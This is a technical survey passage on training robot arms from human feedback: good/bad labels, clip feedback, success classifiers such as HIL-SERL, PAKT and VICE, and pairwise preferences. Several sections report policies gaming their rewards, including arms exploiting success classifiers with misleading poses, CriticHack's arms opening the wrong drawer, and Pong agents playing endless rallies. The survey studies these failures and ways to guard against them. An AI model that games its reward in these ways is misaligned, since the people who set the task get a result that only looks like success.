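The same good-or-bad labels can fit two scoring rules that favor different policies. Suppose each attempt starts at −1, gains 2 points if the arm opens the drawer, and loses points if it hits the cabinet. A person labels one attempt good because the arm opens the drawer without hitting the cabinet. She labels two others bad, one where it opens the drawer but hits the cabinet and one where it does neither. These attempts score 1, −0.5 and −1 with a penalty of 1.5, and 1, −14 and −1 with a penalty of 15. Both penalties fit the labels, since only the good attempt scores above zero.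 Now compare a fast policy, which opens the drawer in 90% of attempts and hits the cabinet in 20%, with a careful one, which opens it in 60% and never hits the cabinet. Leaving out the −1 that both share, the small penalty favors the fast policy, 1.5 to 1.2, and the large penalty favors the careful one, 1.2 to −1.2. If the person's labels for similar attempts varied enough, their frequencies would distinguish the two penalties, because under the smaller one she would accept 38% of attempts in which the arm opens the drawer but hits the cabinet. If she rejects them all, the labels only show that the penalty is fairly large.

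*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* calls the set of equally plausible rewards the *feasible set*, and offers a framework for measuring how much performance an application loses when an algorithm recovers the wrong one. In the cabinet example, wrongly choosing the careful policy loses 0.3, compared with 2.4 for wrongly choosing the fast one, so a designer who can't ask for more labels should probably choose the careful policy.

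### One label per attempt can be enough

Given all this ambiguity, it isn't obvious that a robot can learn a task from one label per attempt. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, prove that it can, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every attempt lasts H steps.
- The algorithm knows in advance which features φ(τ) of an attempt τ matter. These could be a full record of which action the robot took in which state at each step, or something shorter.
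- The person labels the attempt "good" with probability σ(w · φ(τ)), where w is a fixed list of unknown weights.
- The features have a length of at most 1, and the weights have a length of at most B, which the algorithm also knows.

They measure learning by *regret*, which is how much worse the robot does, summed over all its attempts, than the best possible policy would have done:

regret = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_N)

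Here V* is the probability of a "good" label under the best policy, and V₁ to V_N are the probabilities under the policies the robot used in its N attempts. A regret of 300 after 1,000 attempts means the robot's policies had 300 fewer expected successes than the best policy would have had over the same attempts.

After each attempt, the algorithm refits the weights by cross-entropy. It then adds a bonus for features it has rarely seen and for actions whose effects are still uncertain, and follows the policy with the highest optimistic score. Chatterji and colleagues show that the regret grows no faster than √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, and the bound on it halves when the number of attempts quadruples. The bound also grows with the square root of κ, which measures how flat the sigmoid gets and increases roughly as e^B.

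Finding the policy with the highest optimistic score may take an impractical amount of computation. Chatterji and colleagues give a second algorithm that avoids this. It assumes that the features add up step by step and that the robot can behave in enough different ways to measure each of them. On attempt t, it explores deliberately with probability 1/t^(1/3). Its regret grows as N^(2/3), so halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many attempts, compared with four times for the first algorithm. The theory doesn't give a usable number of attempts for a real arm with either algorithm.

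The best policy in this setting may depend on what happened earlier in the attempt, even if the robot's present situation is identical, because the robot is maximising the probability of a "good" label rather than the expected total. Suppose the arm is holding the handle and can either pull gently, which adds 1 to the total for certain, or yank, which adds or subtracts 5 with equal probability.

| Total so far | Chance of "good" after a gentle pull | Chance of "good" after a yank |
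|---|---|---|
| −3 | 12% | 44% |
| +3 | 98% | 56% |

The arm should gamble only if it has done badly so far. An ordinary policy can't follow this rule because its only input is the current positions of the gripper and drawer. The second algorithm doesn't need the full history, since a few running totals, rounded to a grid, summarise the past well enough. A designer who doesn't want the arm to take bigger risks after a bad start can instead maximise the expected total of the fitted rewards, in which case the gentle pull is always the better choice.

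Later work relaxes the assumption of known features. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses rewards for whole attempts without assuming a linear reward model, and tries to determine exactly when these rewards are statistically as good as rewards for every step.

### What changes with shorter clips

A person could also label each part of an attempt separately. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, cut an attempt of H steps into m clips of equal length and ask how the regret depends on m. Each step has a reward between −r_max and r_max, and the probability that a clip is labeled good is the sigmoid of its total reward. Regret is the best policy's expected total reward minus that of the policy the robot used, summed over K attempts. Under this definition, the best policy doesn't need to remember the past.

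Their algorithm fits the step rewards by cross-entropy and adds random noise to them, with more noise where the labels have provided less information. It then follows whichever policy is best for the noisy rewards, so that it sometimes tries things that might turn out well. Its regret grows as √K, multiplied by several factors, of which one dominates:

exp(H · r_max / 2m)

Du and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, every algorithm has a factor almost this large. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the analysis to rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. Provided that r_max is at least 1/2 and there are enough attempts, they show that on some problem any algorithm's regret must grow at least in proportion to

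exp(H · r_max / 2m) · d · √(Km)

The exponential shrinks quickly as m increases, but √m grows. The table shows both for H · r_max = 10, for example 20 steps worth at most half a point each. The last column gives an estimate of how many labels it takes to reach the same average regret per attempt, assuming the actual regret equals the lower bound.

| Clips per attempt (m) | exp(5/m) | exp(5/m) × √m | Labels needed, relative to m = 5 |
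|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148.4 | 148.4 | 119 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Most of the gain comes from cutting the attempt once. Ten clips give the lowest bound on regret, but five are better if the person's time is scarcer than the robot's, because they need a third fewer labels. With five clips, even a perfect clip has a total of only 2, and the person labels it "good" 88% of the time. As a rule of thumb, clips should be just short enough to leave some doubt about the label.

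The result is quite different if the person reports the total reward of each clip, with some random error, instead of a yes or no. Both papers find that the best achievable regret then hardly depends on m. More clips give more numbers, but each number covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel. So in this model, an occasional noisy score for a whole attempt is about as useful as one for every step. The exponential factor comes from reducing a large total to a single yes or no, not from infrequent feedback.

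### A predictable label carries little information

The sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Suppose one policy has a total of 9 in every attempt and a better one has a total of 10. The person rejects about one attempt in 8,100 from the first and one in 22,000 from the second. For this difference to be twice its standard error, she would have to label about 110,000 attempts from each policy. If she instead splits each attempt into ten clips with equal totals and labels each clip, the totals are 0.9 per clip for the first policy and 1 for the second. She then accepts 71% of the first policy's clips and 73% of the second's, and about 400 attempts from each policy are enough.

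Du and colleagues prove their lower bound with this kind of problem. The right action leads to steps worth r_max and every wrong action to steps worth slightly less, so the person approves of nearly everything she sees.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the robot is for. The worse policy misses a tenth of the achievable reward in every attempt, but if we count successes, as Chatterji and colleagues do, it loses fewer than one in 10,000. That difference won't matter to someone who only wants the drawer open. The sigmoid is also just as flat at the other end, where an untrained arm starts. Improving the total reward from −10 to −9 raises the chance of a "good" label from one in 22,000 to one in 8,100, so the person keeps pressing "bad" even though the arm has improved. The arm's success rate is still far below the best policy's, and the labels give it almost no information to learn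 from.

Information theory gives a way to measure this. If a fraction p of the labels are "good", the average information in a label is at most

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

A good-or-bad label carries an average of 1 bit of information when half the labels are "good", 0.47 bits when 10% are, and about 0.14 bits when 2% are. An arm that succeeds 2% of the time needs about seven labels to yield as much information as one label at a 50% success rate. At 2%, a "good" label carries 5.6 bits and a "bad" one 0.03, so about 80% of the information comes from the rare successes. At this rate, there is a 36% chance that 50 labels include no "good". The same figures apply to an arm that succeeds 98% of the time, with "good" and "bad" swapped.

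The formula gives an upper limit because it measures only how unpredictable the label is. A person who chose labels by tossing a coin would produce a full bit per press but convey nothing about the robot. Very short clips stop helping for the same reason. A clip with a total of 0.1 gets a "good" label 52.5% of the time, so the label is hard to predict, but mainly because the model treats the person's choice as nearly random.

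It makes sense to ask for labels where "good" and "bad" are both likely. Someone could start the arm with its gripper already near the handle, or mix recordings of different quality. Kim and colleagues mixed recordings in their tests of PREC, drawing clips from random, medium and expert behaviour in a ratio of 1:2:2.

### How well the assumptions fit a robot arm

Du and colleagues tested their algorithm on a problem with nine states and five actions, and Liu and colleagues tested theirs on one with 30 states and six actions. A program drew every label from the sigmoid, so these tests couldn't show whether people label that way. The regret fell considerably in both tests as the number of clips increased, and it changed little with noisy sums.

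The exponential factor can't account for much of Liu and colleagues' result, although they present it as matching the theory. They used 24-step attempts with r_max = 0.1, so H · r_max is only 2.4. Increasing the number of clips, m, from one to 24 reduces the factor from 3.3 to 1.05 but raises √m from 1 to 4.9, so the product increases. Their r_max is also below the minimum for their lower bound. A more likely explanation is the algorithm itself, which sets the amount of random exploration with a formula that depends on m. The tests therefore show that this algorithm does better with more clips, but are weaker evidence about other algorithms.

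The theory's rewards are simpler than those of most manipulation tasks. Du and colleagues give each combination of state and action its own number, which is impossible for an arm with continuous positions. Liu and colleagues allow continuous states but need the right features in advance. The Drawer Open reward from section 1 is a weighted sum of its two distance terms, but anyone who knows those terms has already written most of the reward function. The 39 observed numbers wouldn't work as features, because the reward levels off near the target and so isn't a weighted sum of them. The theorems don't cover a neural network that learns its features during training.

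Adding up step rewards also lets good steps offset bad ones. Suppose that in a 50-step clip, 49 steps earn 0.1 each and the arm hits the cabinet once. If the collision has a reward of −3, the total is 1.9 and the model predicts a "good" label with 87% probability. If a person labels every clip with a collision "bad", fitting the model to those labels lowers the collision's reward to about −8, at which point the model predicts "bad" with 95% probability. But in a 500-step attempt, the other 499 steps earn about 50 points, so the model still predicts "good" despite a collision. An arm trained on this reward will accept a collision whenever it gains more than 80 good steps. Fitting the model to whole attempts would instead give a collision a reward of about −53. The fitted reward therefore depends on clip length, even though the person applied the same rule in both cases.

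The sigmoid also assumes that the person's uncertainty depends only on the total. Hardly anyone hesitates over a drawer that is plainly open, whatever the total. But if the gripper hides a peg from the camera, the person may have to guess whether it is in the hole, even if the arm has done everything right. If the model treats these guesses as evidence of a total near zero, it will undervalue good insertions because they are hard to see.

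A related problem is where to cut the recording. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, each clip of ℓ steps adds about exp(ℓ · r_max) to a sum, and the regret bound grows with the square root of that sum. If 20 steps are worth at most half a point each (r_max = 0.5), the square root is about 17 for two clips of 10 steps and 43 for clips of 15 and 5. Equal clips therefore give the lowest bound, and they also had the lowest regret in the paper's simulations. Whether another algorithm could benefit from unequal clips is an open question. On a real arm, though, an equal cut might fall in the middle of a grasp, and a complete grasp may be much easier for a person to judge than two halves. The theory assumes that the person is equally reliable wherever the cuts fall.

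Finally, all these results assume that the person's standard stays fixed. In the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues described in section 2, online participants rated the same step differently depending on how well the dog had performed before. If people do the same with whole clips, a clip that earned "good" in the first hour might earn "bad" in the third, after the arm has improved. A model fitted to both labels would give the clip a total near zero, as if the person had always been undecided about it.

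## Presses that mark success, and the classifiers trained on them

A press can also mean only that the task is done. A person marks camera images that show success, such as a memory module fully in its slot. A success classifier learns to recognise these images, and its output becomes the robot's reward. Each label refers to a single image, so nobody has to work out which part of a long clip earned it. Some of the most reliable skills learned by physical arms came from this method, with real operators rather than scripts marking success. But the operator marks only a few minutes of footage, and the arm then practises against the classifier for an hour or more. If the classifier mistakes some other scene for success, the arm can learn to produce that scene instead.

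### From a held button to a reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present HIL-SERL, a system that trains physical arms from camera images. The procedure has five steps:

1. The operator chooses the cameras, usually including some on the arm's wrist, and crops the images to the area that matters.
2. She steers the arm through the task by remote control about ten times, for some ten seconds each. This takes about five minutes and yields roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else.
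3. A classifier trains on these images until it labels more than 95% of test images correctly. If it keeps making a particular mistake, the operator collects more examples of that kind.
4. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
5. The arm practises, with a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. When the arm gets stuck, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that she pushes and twists to move the gripper.

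The press belongs to the second step. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, follow HIL-SERL's recipe and explain how the marking works. The operator holds down a button while the task counts as done. Every image recorded during that time becomes an example of success, and every other image an example of failure. The classifier f then gives the reward

r = 1 if σ(f(image)) > 0.85, otherwise 0

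where σ is the sigmoid from section 3. The training loss is the same cross-entropy as in that section, but for single images instead of clip totals. Most of the network comes already trained on ordinary photographs and stays fixed, which is probably why so few images are enough.

Holding down a button labels images quickly. At ten images a second, 200 positive examples take 20 seconds, and the 1,500 that Johannsmeier and Narang collect for each task would take two and a half minutes. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, so 200 images from ten insertions may teach the classifier little more than ten separate images would. Once the classifier works, the operator no longer has to press the button. HIL-SERL took about 32,000 robot steps to learn to insert a memory module, or 27 for every image the operator had labelled.

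A slow insertion and a fast one get the same label, but discounting trains the arm to finish sooner. On the memory module, an imitation-trained arm took 8.3 seconds on average and HIL-SERL took 4.8. With HIL-SERL's discount factor of 0.97 and ten steps a second, the value of a success at the start of the attempt is 0.08 for the slower time and 0.23 for the faster one. The reward from the success labels doesn't otherwise depend on how the arm does the task. For tasks that involve grasping, Luo and colleagues add a small hand-written penalty for gripper movements, so not all of the reward comes from the operator.

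### What the labels contributed

Luo and colleagues compare HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, the method from section 2 that learns only from demonstrations and corrections. HG-DAgger had the same number of practice attempts and a comparable amount of correction, but no reward. Each figure comes from 100 test attempts on physical arms.

| Task | Training time | Imitation, no reward | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
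| Insert a memory module | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB cable and plug it in | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |

(For the Jenga tower, where a person can't usefully take over in the middle of a whip stroke, the imitation policy instead learned from 50 demonstrations.) A perfect score in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Even so, these results are far better than anything in sections 2 and 3, and it is tempting to credit the presses. A further comparison on three of the tasks shows why that would be a mistake:

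| Task | Reward only | Reward and 200 demonstrations | Imitation, no reward | Full HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module | 0% | 48% | 29% | 100% |
| Dashboard panel | 0% | 0% | 41% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

With the reward alone, the arm learned none of the three tasks. This is the sparse-reward problem from section 1, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't solve it. Demonstrations solved it for flipping, but the dashboard panel also required corrections during practice.

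On the other hand, human guidance without a reward reached only 29% to 46%. The reward lets the arm practise and learn which of its own variations work, including some faster than anything the operator showed it. On the memory module, the labels and the practice they made possible account for the difference between 29% and 100%, but only because the operator had already brought the arm close to success. Because these comparisons vary the demonstrations and corrections but not the labels, they don't show whether 50 positive images would have been enough, or how much worse the arm would have done with a less accurate classifier.

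HIL-SERL grew out of an earlier system, *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which used demonstrations but no corrections. SERL learned simpler tasks in 25 to 50 minutes each on average, with perfect or near-perfect success rates: inserting a circuit board component, routing a cable and moving an object between bins. But the circuit board task used a hand-written reward based on the gripper's position, so that result is not evidence about success labels.

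PAKT is useful here because it keeps HIL-SERL's type of reward and changes almost everything else. The operator guides the arm by hand instead of with a SpaceMouse, and a new controller makes the arm track its commands more accurately. Johannsmeier and Narang also tested a hybrid with the new controller and the SpaceMouse. They started each version from 20 demonstrations and tested it in 100 attempts on a physical Franka arm.

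| Task | HIL-SERL | Hybrid | PAKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a memory module | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Insert a test fixture | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Insert a busbar (a power conductor) | 85% | 98% | 99% |

The hybrid does as well as PAKT, so the higher success rates on the memory module and busbar seem to come from the controller. A success rate can therefore change by more than ten percentage points while the labelling method stays the same. HIL-SERL scored 100% on a memory module in Luo and colleagues' laboratory and 88% in this one. Guiding the arm by hand mainly saved effort, reducing intervention by 34% to 64% compared with the hybrid. These experiments were small, though. One trained operator, who knew which version was in use, gave all the guidance, and only the memory module figures are averages over repeated training runs.

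### Pictures that look like success

Suppose the arm rests the memory module on top of its slot at an angle where the gripper hides the gap. If the classifier outputs "done", the arm gets no more reward for pushing the module in. Roboticists call this *classifier exploitation*. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to images unlike any in the training data, for which the classifier's output can be badly wrong. When they trained a physical Sawyer arm with an ordinary classifier as its reward, the arm failed every test attempt on all three tasks.

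Even a low error rate per image adds up over an attempt. Suppose the classifier wrongly outputs "done" for 1% of images of unfinished tasks, and an attempt lasts 200 steps, PAKT's limit for the memory module. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 18%.

This error rate can't be worked out from a classifier's reported accuracy alone. HIL-SERL's memory module classifier was 97% accurate. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, with five failures for every success, a classifier that always output "not done" would have been 83% accurate. The HIL-SERL classifier's errors could all have been missed successes. They could also all have been false successes, which with that mix would be 3.6% of the images of unfinished tasks.

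Real errors are not independent either, because neighbouring images look alike and a mistake on one tends to repeat on the next. If each mistake lasts 20 images, an error rate of 1% gives a false success in about 10% of attempts instead of 87%. The 10% figure applies only to an arm that isn't learning. Once the arm has been rewarded in a particular wrong pose, training makes it return there, and an error that occurred in one attempt in ten can end up occurring in nearly all of them.

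The operator can prevent some of this while collecting labels. Johannsmeier and Narang gather about 3,000 negative images per task and deliberately include near misses, such as a half-inserted module, a crooked one, and one touching the wrong slot. These are presumably the poses an arm would otherwise discover for itself. The researchers then freeze the classifier, so it can't learn from anything the arm does later.

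### Why a false success does more harm than a missed one

A classifier can mistakenly reward an unfinished task (a *false positive*) or withhold the reward from a finished one (a *false negative*). Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, argue that false positives are much worse. After a false positive, the arm tries to reach the same wrong state again, whereas after a false negative it can still learn from other successes that earn a reward, though perhaps more slowly.

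Failures also far outnumber successes at first. Suppose an untrained arm is at its goal in 10 of 1,000 steps. If the classifier misses 10% of the successes, the arm gets nine rewards, all correct. If the classifier instead catches every success but mistakenly rewards 10% of the other 990 steps, the arm gets ten correct rewards and 99 false ones, so about 91% of its rewards are false.

Lin and colleagues tested the argument on an arm that had to reach a point. The labels came from a program rather than a person. The program calculated the correct reward and then flipped it at random, with separate probabilities for false positives and false negatives. The arm learned the task even with a very high false-negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate increased.

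The test may understate the danger from a real classifier. If errors occur at random, no wrong position earns more than any other on average, and the goal still earns the most. A classifier that mistakes a tilted module for a seated one does so every time, so the arm can learn to leave the module tilted.

A classifier that misses a success in one image often catches it in a later one. If it misses 30% of images of a finished task, its errors are independent, and the module stays in its slot for five images, the chance of missing all five is only 0.2%. This is a good reason to use a strict threshold such as PAKT's 0.85, which produces more false negatives but fewer false positives. Extra images don't help when a success looks unlike every positive example, such as a book in a different gap on the shelf, because the classifier may miss it in every image.

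Lin and colleagues took the idea to its limit by rewarding the arm only if its camera image exactly matches an image of the goal. This eliminates false positives but produces a false negative nearly every time the arm succeeds. To learn from such a strict reward, the algorithm revisits past attempts and treats whatever the arm reached as its goal. This works for a robot that must learn to reach any goal it is shown, such as a given arrangement of a rope, but it requires a picture of the exact outcome.

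### Treating the robot's own attempts as failures

An operator can't anticipate every misleading pose, but the arm will produce images of the ones it finds. Fu and colleagues' method, VICE (variational inverse control with events), trains the classifier on these images. The person supplies only examples of success. VICE treats every image from the robot's practice as a failure and keeps training the classifier as the arm learns. If the arm starts to rest the module on top of the slot, images of that pose accumulate among the failures, and the reward for that pose drops.

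This labels genuine successes as failures too, which looks like a serious flaw. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and robot images, and a fraction q of the robot images show real successes that look like the examples. For an image of success, the best output is then

1 / (1 + q)

The classifier's output for a genuine success is 1 when the arm never succeeds, 0.67 when half of the arm's images show success and 0.5 when all of them do. A misleading pose appears only among the failures, so its output goes towards 0. The genuine success still scores higher, but its output falls below 0.85 once more than about 18% of the arm's images show success. An arm that had just begun to succeed would therefore lose its reward under PAKT's threshold.

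SERL and Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the predicted probability p instead:

r = log p

When the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's output, an output of 0.5 gives a reward of −0.7, 0.01 gives −4.6 and 0.0001 gives −9.2. With a threshold of 0.85, all three would count as failures, but with the logarithm the reward still rises with the output. Singh and colleagues found that the probability often rises smoothly as the arm approaches its goal. To encourage this, they also train the classifier on blended images, so that a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets a label of 0.7.

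The full version of VICE compares the network's output f with the policy's own probability of choosing the action, π(a | s):

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s))

Training pushes D towards 1 for the success examples and towards 0 for the robot's own experience. In theory, f converges to the log probability of success, and the arm uses f as its reward. The original version required the person to supply an action with each example, which is awkward when the example is just a photograph. Singh and colleagues used the current policy to fill in the action. They also made the method reuse old experience, because the original needed millions of robot steps, which is impractical on a physical arm.

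Another weakness of VICE is that it learns what success looks like only from the examples it gets at the start. If there are too few, the classifier fits them too closely and counts successes that look different as failures. Singh and colleagues report that the original VICE usually needed around 50,000 success images when it learned from a camera.

### Asking about the most convincing picture

Singh and colleagues reduced this to 80 images and a few dozen button presses. Every few hundred steps, their algorithm, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), shows the person the recent image with the highest predicted probability of success, and the person answers whether the task is done.

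The choice of image is unusual. A label carries the most information when "yes" and "no" are equally likely (Section 3), and a standard approach is to ask about the most uncertain image. Singh and colleagues tried this and got poor results. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it gives no false positives where the arm is trying to go, which is toward the images with the highest predictions.

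They tested an ordinary classifier, VICE, queries and a combination of VICE with queries on a physical arm, with ten test attempts each:

| Task | Training time | Queries | Ordinary classifier | VICE | Queries | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 h | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 h | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 h | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

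Each percentage comes from only ten attempts, so the difference between 60% and 100% is uncertain, but the ordinary classifier's failures are clear. Each method on its own struggled with the bookshelf task, where the shelf had more than one free gap and success could look different between attempts.

When button presses are combined with VICE, a "yes" adds a new picture of success, while a "no" changes nothing, because VICE already counts every robot image as a failure. All the improvement over VICE alone therefore comes from the "yes" answers. On the mug task, at most 25 of them raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

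Nobody demonstrated these tasks or took over the arm, so photographs of success and a few dozen presses can be enough to train a physical arm. In HIL-SERL, the arm learned nothing from the reward alone. One possible reason for the difference is that placing a mug on a coaster leaves more room for error than inserting a memory module into a slot. Another is that log p gives the arm feedback as it approaches the goal, while HIL-SERL's reward stays at 0 until the task is complete. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which reason matters more.

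### General reward models and the wrong drawer

Training a new classifier for every task is tedious, and some researchers are trying to replace it with a single model for many tasks. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are two such models. They take camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and output a score. Neither learned from one operator's presses on one task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested what happens when a policy trains against them. (These are Jiaxuan Luo and Xingguo Xu, not the Jianlan Luo and Charles Xu who built HIL-SERL.)

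In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle one of several drawers. Its starting policy, trained by imitation, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper one in 14.1%. Each training run then consisted of 5,040 practice attempts. The simulator, which tracks the position of every drawer, scored 512 test attempts per policy. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

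| Reward during training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone tracking only the success rate would have seen steady improvement with all three rewards. The effect also appeared on a physical Franka arm, with 120 attempts per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%.

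Robometer's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. If the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, this drops to 54%, which is close to chance. The overall figure is higher because most failures barely move any drawer and are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that maximises reward but penalises departures from the initial policy. Each attempt becomes more or less likely according to its score:

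new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k · score)

Here k measures how strongly training favours high scores. If k is small, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success. As an illustration, take k = 2 and suppose every attempt with a given outcome gets that outcome's average score:

| Outcome | Average Robometer score | Share before | Share predicted | Share measured |
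|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | about 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

The arm replaces low-scoring failures with high-scoring attempts, which include both successes and failures. Because k = 2 was chosen by hand, the close match isn't independent evidence, but Luo and colleagues also made several predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, they predicted that one of three arrangements would lead the arm to stack the wrong block more often. Training raised that error from 20% to 69% in this arrangement and eliminated it in the other two.

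A success threshold wouldn't have fixed the drawer task. Robometer's training recipe ends an attempt when the model's predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the prediction exceeded that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes. Rendering each attempt again with the other drawers in their original positions, then scoring the new images, did work. The arm could no longer gain reward by moving those drawers, and its results became similar to those with the true reward. This requires a simulator, because images of a physical attempt can't be retaken with the other drawers put back.

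None of this measures how often an arm would exploit a classifier trained on one operator's presses. Robometer ignored which drawer the instruction named. A classifier for a single task receives no instruction, but it could make a similar mistake if the operator's failure images never showed the wrong drawer open, because "a drawer is open" would then fit all of her labels. PAKT's images of a module at the wrong slot guard against this kind of mistake.

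The nearest equivalent in CriticHack is a small classifier that Luo and colleagues trained only for the drawer task, using labels for 384 attempts. On attempts from a different set of policies, it scored successes above wrong-drawer failures 86% of the time, compared with 37% for Robometer, and training on it raised the success rate without increasing wrong-drawer failures. This is encouraging for task-specific labels, but these labels came from the simulator and had no errors. Many of the labelled attempts also came from policies that had already trained against a reward, so the classifier had examples of how such policies behave, which an operator who labels a few minutes of footage before training can't provide.

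The rule about average scores also applies to a press-trained classifier. If the reward is 0 or 1, an outcome's average score is the share of such attempts that trigger the classifier. Suppose that 10% of an untrained arm's attempts trigger it, but 30% of those that end in the wrong slot do. Training will then make wrong-slot insertions more common at first, even if the classifier also detects nearly every correct one. Luo and colleagues suggest comparing these rates before training, and needed between 120 and 512 attempts to do so. At ten seconds each, a person could label even 512 attempts from video in less than an hour and a half.

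## Learning from pairwise preferences in manipulation tasks

In the feedback described so far, a person judges one thing at a time, such as an action, a clip or a picture. With a pairwise preference, she watches two clips and picks the better one. She doesn't need a fixed standard for "good", and her choice can be useful even if both clips show failures. Simulated arms have learned to open doors almost without fail from thousands of such choices, but those choices came from a scripted teacher. Real people provided the labels in two of the studies below, one mostly on simulated walking robots and the other on a physical arm.

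### From a choice to a reward

As in section 3, a reward model gives each step a number, and the sum over a clip is its predicted total. Call the totals of the two clips R̂₁ and R̂₂. The Bradley-Terry model converts them into the probability P that the person prefers the first clip:

P = e^R̂₁ / (e^R̂₁ + e^R̂₂) = σ(R̂₁ − R̂₂)

Totals of 3 and 2 give σ(1), or about 73%, as do totals of 103 and 102, because only the difference matters. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts who will win.

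The loss is again the cross-entropy:

loss = −μ · log P − (1 − μ) · log(1 − P)

Here μ is 1 if the person picks the first clip, 0 if she picks the second and ½ if she calls it a tie. If the model predicts a 73% chance that she picks the first clip, the loss is 0.31 when she does and 1.31 when she picks the second.

Training raises the reward of every step in the chosen clip and lowers the reward of every step in the other clip by the same amount. If both clips show the same approach to the drawer handle and only the chosen one also shows the pull, the two adjustments to the approach cancel out and the pull gets the credit. A single good-or-bad label on the successful clip would credit the approach and the pull equally.

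### Seven hundred human choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that this works with neural networks and real people. In their system, the robot practises against the current reward model while people compare clips from its recent practice and the reward model trains on all the choices so far. The clips last one to two seconds, and people can also answer "tie" or "can't tell".

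Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person almost never picks a much worse clip, but real people sometimes hit the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore correct the formula by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks. Most involve walking, running or balancing, and the closest to manipulation is Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target. For each task, a person made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, or about 35 minutes to an hour of work. Contractors who didn't know the algorithm made most of the comparisons, but one of the researchers made those for Reacher and for a running robot.

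The robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They learned about as much from 700 human choices as from 350 to 700 choices by a scripted teacher. These estimates are rough because each task had only one training run with human labels. On one task, a four-legged robot did better with human labels than with scripted ones, apparently because people were told to favour clips in which it stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less helpful.

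People could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. One robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour.

In experiments with a scripted teacher, the timing of the comparisons mattered. If the script made them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the trained behaviour could be bizarre. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies. This happened because the reward model had stopped learning and couldn't correct its mistakes about behaviour that appeared later, a problem similar to the classifier exploitation in section 4.

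### Reusing old experience

Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with a method that learns only from recent practice. They chose it partly because the reward model keeps changing, so rewards calculated earlier may no longer match it. But discarding old experience is wasteful when a robot may need millions of steps to learn. *PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, keeps the old experience and recalculates its rewards with the current model.

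The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before anyone answers a question, the arm explores with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This *unsupervised pre-training* gives the teacher a variety of behaviour to compare. An untrained arm would mostly twitch, and one twitch is hard to prefer to another.
2. The teacher compares pairs of clips, and the reward model trains on the answers.
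3. The algorithm goes back through all stored experience and replaces every old reward with the new model's output. This step is called *relabelling*.
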